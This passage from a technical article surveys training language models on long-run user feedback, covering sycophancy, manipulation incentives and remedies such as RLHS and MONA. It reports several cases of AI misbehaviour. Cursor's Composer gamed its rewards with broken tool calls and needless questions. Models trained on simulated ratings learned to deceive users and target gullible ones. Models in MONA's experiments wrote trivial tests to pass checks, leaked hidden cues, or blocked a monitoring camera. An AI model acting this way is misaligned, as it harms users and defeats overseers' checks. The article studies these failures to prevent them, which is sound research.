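| Weight on hearts in training | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship advice and companionship, and the model's tone became noticeably more cheerful.

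People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The model learned to end conversations. Both trained versions ended their replies with a follow-up question only about half as often as the original, and in one example the model answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. The one-step reward never counted later turns, so it didn't penalize the model for cutting a conversation short.

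The evidence for the smaller gain, 9.7%, is weak. Han and colleagues calculated a p-value of 0.034 by treating every prompt as independent, but they had randomised by user, and one person can send many prompts. If correlation between prompts from the same user raised the variance by even a fifth, the gain would no longer be significant at the usual 5% level. The 28% gain would remain significant after a much larger correction.

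Hearts are also only a stand-in for satisfaction. Han and colleagues chose them partly because new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. The odds were 8% higher for every ten percentage points more hearts. But people who already like chatbots may both give more hearts and come back, in which case getting other users to give more hearts won't make those users return. The live test measured hearts, so it can't show whether increasing them brings users back.

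### Learning from corrections

Jin and colleagues use the many messages in which users say what was wrong with a reply. Llama-3.1-8B rewrites the criticised reply based on the user's next message, and a reward model discards rewrites that score lower than the original. DPO then trains the model to prefer the remaining rewrites to the originals. The training is one-step and uses logged conversations, so no user talked to the model while it was learning. The model also receives a short profile of each user's tastes, which a language model summarised from that user's earlier conversations.

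The researchers used OpenAI's o3 to judge the model's replies against ChatGPT's original ones. The model's win rate rose from 31.3% before training to 54.9% after. A model trained on rewrites made without the user's feedback reached 47.3%, so the feedback contributed about a third of the gain. Filtering mattered even more, since the gain without it was only 2.5 points. In a small check with ten people, the trained model beat the untrained one 72.6% of the time.

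To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, Jin and colleagues replaced its replies with new ones from Llama but kept the users' messages. A user's complaint may therefore be about a ChatGPT reply that is no longer in the data, which may explain part of the need for filtering. Replacing replies in a log can always create this mismatch, and only new conversations with the trained model would remove it.

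### When feedback takes seconds

Code completion is a much easier case. The code editor Cursor has a model called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and the programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion almost at once. Even if only one request in ten led to a suggestion, the 10,000 outcomes needed to detect a two-point difference between two replies would arrive in about 22 seconds.

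According to ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale*, Cursor trains Tab with policy gradients on these decisions and needs 1.5 to 2 hours to deploy a version and collect new data from it. The aim is to show a suggestion only when it is likely enough to be accepted. For example, if acceptance earned three points, rejection lost one and showing nothing earned zero, a suggestion would be worth showing when its chance of acceptance was above 25%. Cursor reports that the new Tab makes 21% fewer suggestions and has a 28% higher acceptance rate. A one-step reward suits this task because each suggestion is a single decision.

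Using Composer, Cursor's coding agent, is closer to a conversation, because the agent may work through many steps and the programmer can reply. Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and can release an improved version as often as every five hours. According to a daily.dev summary of a live comparison, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

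The same summary describes two ways Composer gamed its rewards. It sometimes made broken tool calls to avoid a negative reward, and it put off edits by asking unnecessary questions, since a programmer can't reject an edit the agent hasn't made. A short-sighted reward can therefore produce too many questions as well as too few, depending on what it penalises. A Q-function that accounted for later edits would remove most of the benefit of stalling.

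Training on real use has another advantage over simulation, where a model can sometimes detect that its environment is fake and then tries tricks it wouldn't use in production. The Cursor researcher Federico Cassano explains this in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*.

### Few outcomes and changing users

None of the research papers above trained a large language model on conversations with real users using a Q-function that spans several turns, partly for statistical reasons. Jaques and colleagues used such a Q-function with real users, but their models were small and they had little data. Han and colleagues had a large model and many users, but used a one-step reward. Jiang and colleagues designed IterPO for repeated deployment but tested it only in simulated negotiations.

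If a support service has 10,000 conversations a month and 5% of customers answer a survey about whether their problem was solved, it collects 500 outcomes a month and would need 20 months to collect 10,000. When the outcome is whether the person is still a customer after 30 days, each round of training also has to wait at least a month for its last labels.

The problems users bring can change between one model version and the next. Suppose a model always solves 80% of easy problems and 40% of hard ones. In January, 70% of the problems are easy, and the model solves 68% overall. In February, after a faulty product update, only 40% are easy, and it solves 56%. A comparison between a January version and a February version would include this 12-point drop, which the model did not cause. For this reason, Irvine and colleagues report only differences between groups that used the app at the same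 time.

A Q-function trained on several months of conversations can be wrong in the same way. If the January version asked more questions and January's problems were easier, the Q-function may overestimate the value of asking questions, unless the history shows how hard each problem was. The remaining users are also a selected group, since those who disliked earlier versions have already left.

### Hidden causes

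Larger logs don't help with confounding, which occurs when something outside the transcript affects both the reply and the outcome. Suppose half the callers to a helpline are calm and half are upset, which the staff can hear but the transcript doesn't show. Asking a clarifying question raises the success rate from 70% to 80% with calm callers and from 30% to 40% with upset ones. The staff ask it of 20% of the calm callers and 80% of the upset ones.

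| | Success when staff ask | Success when they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Calm callers | 80% | 70% |
| Upset callers | 40% | 30% |
| All callers in the log | 48% | 62% |

The question helps everyone by ten points, but it looks harmful in the log because staff mostly ask it when a call is already going badly. A Q-function fitted to these transcripts would give the question too low a value, and a policy based on it would avoid asking. Adding a million more calls would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

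Logs from a language model are safer in this respect. If the model wrote every reply itself and the log contains everything the model saw, then only random sampling determined which of two replies it gave to the same history. The danger returns when people intervene. For example, sales staff who review a model's drafts may send a bold offer only to customers they know are keen, which makes bold offers look better than they are.

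Randomisation fixes the problem. If the helpline chose by coin toss when to ask the question, the success rates would be 60% with it and 50% without it. Randomising between two versions of a model is easy, but randomising every turn of a conversation is harder, because nobody would want to send some of the random replies to a customer.

### Why importance weights multiply

Developers would often like to know how well a new policy would do before they let it talk to anyone. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from conversations held by the old policy. The standard correction weights each conversation's return by how much more likely the new policy was to write the same replies:

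$$W = \prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The probabilities of the user's messages drop out of $W$, as they do from the policy gradient. The average of $W$ times the return is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's value, provided that the old policy had some chance of giving every reply the new one might give.

For a single decision this works well. In the deposit example, suppose that the old policy asks 20% of the time and the new one 86%. Conversations that open with the question get a weight of $0.86/0.20 = 4.3$, and the others get $0.14/0.80 = 0.175$. The weighted average is

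$$0.2 \times 4.3 \times 0.72 + 0.8 \times 0.175 \times 0.40 \approx 0.675,$$

which is exactly the new policy's success rate.

The ratios multiply over many turns. Suppose there are two kinds of reply at each turn. The old policy picks each half the time, while the new one picks the first kind 75% of the time. The ratio is 1.5 for the first kind and 0.5 for the second. A ten-turn conversation with only first-kind replies has a weight of $1.5^{10} \approx 58$, and one with only second-kind replies has a weight of about 0.001.

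Only about one conversation in 1,000 gets the weight of 58, and whether it happened to succeed noticeably changes the whole estimate. A common way to measure this problem is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted conversations that would give about the same precision. The average squared ratio per turn is $0.5 \times 1.5^2 + 0.5 \times 0.5^2 = 1.25$, which compounds over ten turns to $1.25^{10} \approx 9.3$, so 1,000 logged conversations have an effective sample size of about 107. At twenty turns, it is about 12.

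Language models make this worse because the ratio for a reply is itself the product of its tokens' ratios. If the new policy gives each token of a 100-token reply a probability 1% higher, the ratio for the reply is 2.7. After ten such replies, the ratio for the conversation is about 21,000.

Trainers can cap the weights, but the estimate is then biased towards the old policy's results. Another difficulty is that logs of human staff don't record how likely a person was to say something else. IterPO avoids weights by discarding old conversations, and TD methods do so by relying on a critic.

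### MultiScale Contextual Bandits

*MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (Rastogi, Saito and Joachims, 2025) avoids the product of ratios by making one slow decision per conversation or per month. It uses plentiful quick signals, such as clicks or ratings of single replies, to train a family of policies that differ in one setting. The scarce slow outcomes are then needed only to train a second policy, which chooses the setting for each user.

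The trainer can build the family of policies by modifying a finished policy, for example by changing how randomly it picks words, or by changing the reward so that each policy gives different weights to goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness. In practice, a single model can replace the whole family if it receives the weights as part of its input.

The second policy learns by maximising

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(c_i \mid x_i)}{p_i}\, r_i,$$

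where $x_i$ describes the user, $c_i$ is the setting that the logs used, $p_i$ is the recorded probability of choosing it and $r_i$ is the slow outcome. There is one ratio for the whole conversation, however many turns it has. If the logs chose among three settings at random, no weight can exceed 3, as long as the model behind each setting stays the same.

There is also less to estimate from the outcomes. Changing a setting affects every reply, so it may shift success far more than changing a single reply would, and a larger difference takes fewer conversations to detect. In an idealised calculation by Rastogi and colleagues, a policy has 50 parameters, and quick signals are enough to learn 49 of them well. Learning the last one from slow outcomes takes about 98% fewer outcomes than learning all 50 that way.

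Tests of the method used five-turn conversations that began with questions from Anthropic's dialogue data. A language model played users such as a child or an expert and rated each reply. After the fifth turn, another model judged whether that user would be satisfied with the conversation as a whole. Choosing the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness for each kind of user gave higher final satisfaction than any policy that treated all users alike. Optimising the rating of each reply did worse, because some harmful replies seemed acceptable on their own but spoiled the conversation.

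The experiment simulated both the users and the slow outcome, so it didn't involve the months of waiting that the method is meant to handle. Rastogi and colleagues list the lack of public data with both quick and slow outcomes as a limitation, and say they have begun working with companies on real applications.

The method is also coarser than a Q-function. In the deposit example, it could learn that new customers do better with a setting that asks more questions. But it doesn't credit the slow outcome to individual replies, so it couldn't learn that the question about who holds the deposit is worth asking and the next one isn't.

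## Does training on long-run outcomes teach models to influence their users?

A Q-function credits a reply with everything that follows it, and in a conversation much of what follows is the user's reaction. This is useful when the reward is a fact about the world, such as whether the user got a deposit back. But if the reward is the user's rating, a reply can also get credit for changing the user in ways that raise the rating.

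### How influence earns credit

Suppose the users in the deposit example end each conversation with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and this rating is the only reward. A model that opens by asking who has the deposit solves 72% of problems. If 90% of the users whose problems it solves give a thumbs-up, and 10% of the others do, the average reward is 0.676.

Now suppose the model's question also includes a false warning that hardly anyone ever gets a deposit back. Some users get discouraged, so the model solves only 60% of problems. But the warning also lowers users' expectations. Of the users who succeed, 95% now give a thumbs-up, and so do half of those who fail, because they blame the landlord instead of the model. The average reward rises to 0.77.

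A better critic won't fix this, because the warning does raise ratings. If the model gave the warning in 5% of conversations before training, it will give it in 12% afterwards with $\beta = 0.1$, and in 85% with $\beta = 0.02$. The model needs no intention to manipulate anyone, because the policy gradient makes replies more likely if good ratings tend to follow them.

A rater who sees only the opening reply gives no credit for the goodwill it creates later, so most of the incentive for this kind of plan disappears. Flattery within a single reply can still earn a higher reward. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training increases it when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the model's high-scoring replies. For example, if a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time and the reward model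 scores agreement 0.1 higher, training with $\beta = 0.1$ doubles the rate to about 40%.

With a longer horizon, influencing a user has more time to increase total reward. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a simplified setting in which one action permanently switches a user to new preferences, and the user scores each moment by their current preferences. If the best average reward is higher after the switch than without it, switching the user is optimal once the horizon is long enough.

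But a longer horizon can also remove an incentive to influence users. Clickbait gets a click now but loses trust later, so a system trained with a horizon of one has an incentive to use it, which disappears when the system counts the later losses. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to prevent unwanted influence.

### Manipulating simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that already had safety training, on ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). In each round, the model held new conversations with another language model, which played the user and rated the replies. The researchers then used KTO to train the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations. They chose settings where they expected problems.

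| Setting | Turns | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | 1 | To encourage harmful habits that the user wanted to continue |
| Booking a ticket with a broken tool | 2 | To lie about the booking, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | 2 | To leave out the dangers and nudge the user to go ahead |
| Political questions | 1 | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

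These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning those users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage them and gave the rest appropriate advice. The background notes made the gameable users easy to spot by describing them as gullible or too dependent on their therapist, but the researchers report that targeting also emerged without this description.

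The problem is hard to detect when the model targets gameable users. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety data didn't help much, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. The researchers also tried having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, the filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to discourage the trip instead, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

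This is good evidence that flawed ratings can teach manipulation, but not much evidence about the effect of long horizons. Two of the four settings consist of a single reply. In the setting that depends most on later effects, a user who goes ahead with a risky choice has a good experience and then rates the model more highly. Williams and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic. They also tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. They blame unstable training and plausibly expect better long-horizon methods to make manipulation more effective, but their experiments don't show this.

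In later work, El and Zou (2025) report in *Moloch's Bargain* that misalignment also emerges when language models compete for the approval of a simulated audience. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that in conversations with people, the models were more sycophantic than the users, and sycophancy on one side tended to increase it on the other. Simulated users were more sycophantic than the model, which became less sycophantic as they became more so. Simulations could therefore miss the way sycophancy escalates in real conversations.

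### Do real people reward it?

Williams and colleagues did not test real users, partly for ethical reasons. Other studies suggest that their assumption about ratings is realistic for at least some people.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment in which people who received sycophantic replies felt more strongly that they were in the right and were less willing to repair a conflict. They also rated the replies as better, trusted the model more and said they were more likely to use it again. A developer who looked only at ratings and return visits would not have noticed the problem.

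*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked at feedback from users of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and found that conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received a thumbs-up more often than average. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies also sometimes preferred more disempowering ones. The paper allows for a more innocent explanation, that many people may simply want to defer to an assistant.

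Training can make a model better at changing people's minds. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people. Post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and where it did so, it also made the models' claims less accurate. But some of these models had been trained explicitly to persuade, so the study doesn't show how often a model would learn persuasion as a way to get better ratings.

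### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday.

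In the update, OpenAI added a reward to its one-step training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the user ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI published no experiment separating the causes.

OpenAI's checks before release failed to catch the model's sycophancy. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the positive numbers.

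In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This helps only if the long-term measure falls when the model flatters users. ProPakistani's *OpenAI Knew ChatGPT Was Dangerously Sycophantic* (2025), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that users in live tests were more likely to return when the chatbot was overly validating. Rewarding return visits, one of the measures of success on Chai, would have trained the same sycophancy into the model.

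The harm may have been serious. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* says the same investigation found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases are a strong reason for concern, but without a comparison group we can't tell how many of the crises the training caused. They also involve a product trained on short-term feedback. Nobody has yet trained a large language model on real users' long-run ratings and measured whether it manipulates them more than a one-step version does.

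### RLHS: rate the advice after seeing the result

One remedy is to delay the rating. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that someone who rates advice straight after a conversation has to predict how well it will work out, and that the advice itself influences this prediction. For example, a customer who is falsely told that a television has 8K resolution may be happy with the advice until the television arrives and turns out not to have it.

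In RLHS (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), a language model simulates the user's decision and its consequences, and the rater sees both before giving a rating. The consequences can be simulated without the conversation, so the model being trained can't make a simulated television better by describing it well.

The researchers' main test is an online shop. The assistant knows the prices and features of three products, while the customer has one requirement and can learn about the features only by asking. The true utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product fails the requirement. If the product is suitable, the utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when a $1,000 product would have met the requirement gives 0.67.

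A Llama-2 model trained with PPO on immediate ratings received an average rating of 0.97 from simulated customers, on a scale from −1 to 1. But its true utility was −0.71, because it falsely claimed that products met the customer's requirement. Training on hindsight ratings, which customers gave after seeing simulated consequences, raised true utility to 0.18 and lowered the average rating to 0.41. When the assistant's own small model simulated the consequences, true utility was still 0.12, so the simulation didn't have to be very accurate.

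The researchers then tested two Llama-3 models with 200 people, who received a requirement, questioned one of the assistants and decided what to buy.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An assistant trained on immediate ratings and one trained with hindsight seemed equally good to people until they learned what they had bought. The one trained on immediate ratings had misled them, and hindsight training greatly reduced the harm, even though simulated raters had supplied all the training labels. The purchases were imaginary, and the assistants' answers were written in advance.

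Looking far enough ahead is expensive. Liang and colleagues prove that if raters see $N$ steps of consequences, the difference they perceive between two outcomes is off by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, getting this below 0.1 takes 43 steps. The researchers acknowledge that a simple simulation may also miss complicated chains of cause and effect.

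Some consequences also stay hidden. In the human study, people who didn't buy anything got no further information. If the same were true of raters in training, a model could claim that no product was suitable, and they wouldn't find out if it was wrong. This would be similar to how Williams's booking assistant talked people out of their trips.

Hindsight would not remove the false warning in the deposit example either. When those users rate the model, they already know whether they got their money back, and the warning works by changing what they think of that result.

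### MONA: judge each step before seeing the result

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose nearly the opposite. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Training stays one-step, so later rewards never flow back to earlier actions. An overseer who looks ahead supplies the missing part of the score:

$$\pi(s_t) = \arg\max_a\big[r(s_t,a) + r^A(s_t,a)\big].$$

Here $r^A$ is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. It replaces $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ in the Q-function, but the overseer may not observe what the action leads to. In the deposit example, an overseer can see why asking who has the deposit should help and will therefore approve of it. The false warning gets no reward unless it looks like good advice, no matter how much it would raise later ratings.

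Farquhar and colleagues use causal diagrams to prove that ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to control all later states and rewards. Under MONA, the agent has an incentive to control only the current reward and approval, so it may still try to fool the overseer about the current step.

They tested this in three settings, none involving a user:

- **Writing code.** A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. The tests earned a reward for being correct, even if they were trivial. Ordinary training taught the model to write easy tests and then bad code that passed them. With MONA, its measured reward was lower but its code was better on proper tests.
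- **Judging loans.** The same kind of model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. In the data, nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA didn't.
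- **Pushing blocks.** In a small grid world, an agent should push one block into a hole, at which point a camera ends the episode. With a long horizon, the agent blocked the camera and collected two rewards.

In the two language-model settings, both kinds of training used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards affected earlier steps. These settings therefore provide the cleanest evidence that a longer horizon can itself cause the problem, but their episodes have only two steps. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) has since reproduced the grid-world result and begun testing learned models of approval.

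In a further experiment directly relevant to RLHS, the researchers based approval for the loan summaries on what happened when a frozen copy of the model continued from them. The hidden hints came back, because summaries that leaked nationality led to better decisions. Farquhar and colleagues argue that hindsight feedback carries this risk in general. The same objection applies to CollabLLM and REFUEL, which also score replies by continuing the conversation.

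MONA's drawback is that the model learns only what the overseer can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, a winning Go move by the program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. A more ordinary example would be a support chat whose overseers think clarifying questions waste time. The model wouldn't learn to ask them, even if thousands of finished conversations showed that they help. Correcting this kind of misjudgement was the main reason to train on long-run outcomes.

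MONA also can't stop flattery within a single reply, so it wouldn't have prevented the GPT-4o problem. Farquhar and colleagues say that the systems of early 2025 probably didn't need MONA, and that developers should first improve their monitoring. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also expects MONA to reduce performance and warns that a very capable agent could still exploit the overseer's approval. A compromise is to count actual rewards for the next few steps and use the overseer's forecast for later ones. In the grid world, counting actual rewards over more steps generally improved performance but also made cheating more common.

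When someone can check the results of advice, the case for RLHS is stronger, since it has helped real people in an experiment. MONA's advantage is greatest when a model could tamper with the check, but the evidence for it so far comes only from artificial tasks.

### Which preferences should count?

RLHS and MONA both depend on a fixed idea of what is good for the user. Liang and colleagues' definition of utility, for example, uses one fixed set of preferences. But suppose the warning about deposits convinces a user that the money isn't worth a fight, and a year later they are still glad they let it go. The user would rate the warning favourably at any later date, even though they wanted the money when they first wrote to the model.

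Carroll and colleagues represent this problem by letting the reward function change:

$$R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where $\theta_t$ is the user's cognitive state at step $t$, including preferences, beliefs and mood. The model's actions can affect $\theta_t$. The same event can then have different scores under different states, and the mathematics doesn't tell us which one to maximise.

In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but he would want more if he came to believe them. Showing him the first one scores −100 by his original standards, and showing him each later one scores +100 by his new standards. If the objective adds up Bob's scores at each step, converting him gives a positive total from the third step on.

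Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences removes that incentive. But if he already believes the theories when training starts, the model will keep him believing, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate living as one. An assistant that serves his initial preferences pushes him into that life and keeps him there.

Carroll and colleagues examine six other objectives and find flaws in all of them.

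| Preferences that count | Problem |
|---|---|
| Those the user has at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Those the user would have developed without the AI | The model can't help the user improve on them, and may still cause unwanted influence |
| Those the user has at each moment, with no influence allowed | The model may be able to do almost nothing |
| Those the user has now, looking one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the model is less capable |
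| One set chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and serving it can still change the user |
| All of them, with the model at least as good as inaction by each | Inaction may be the only option left |

They compare standard RLHF to the objective based on final preferences, because annotators judge a reply after reading it. RLHS collects the judgement even later, so it corrects false expectations but doesn't protect against changed standards.

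Forbidding all influence isn't a good answer, since people go to tutors and therapists to change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that alignment should follow some changes in people's moral preferences and ignore others, depending on what caused them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that people partly form their preferences through the interaction, so a system helps produce the signals it is trained on.

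Ratings alone don't show why a user changed their mind. One user might drop a claim after an accurate account of the costs, and another after a false warning, and both might give the model a thumbs-up. To tell these cases apart, someone has to check whether what the model said was true.
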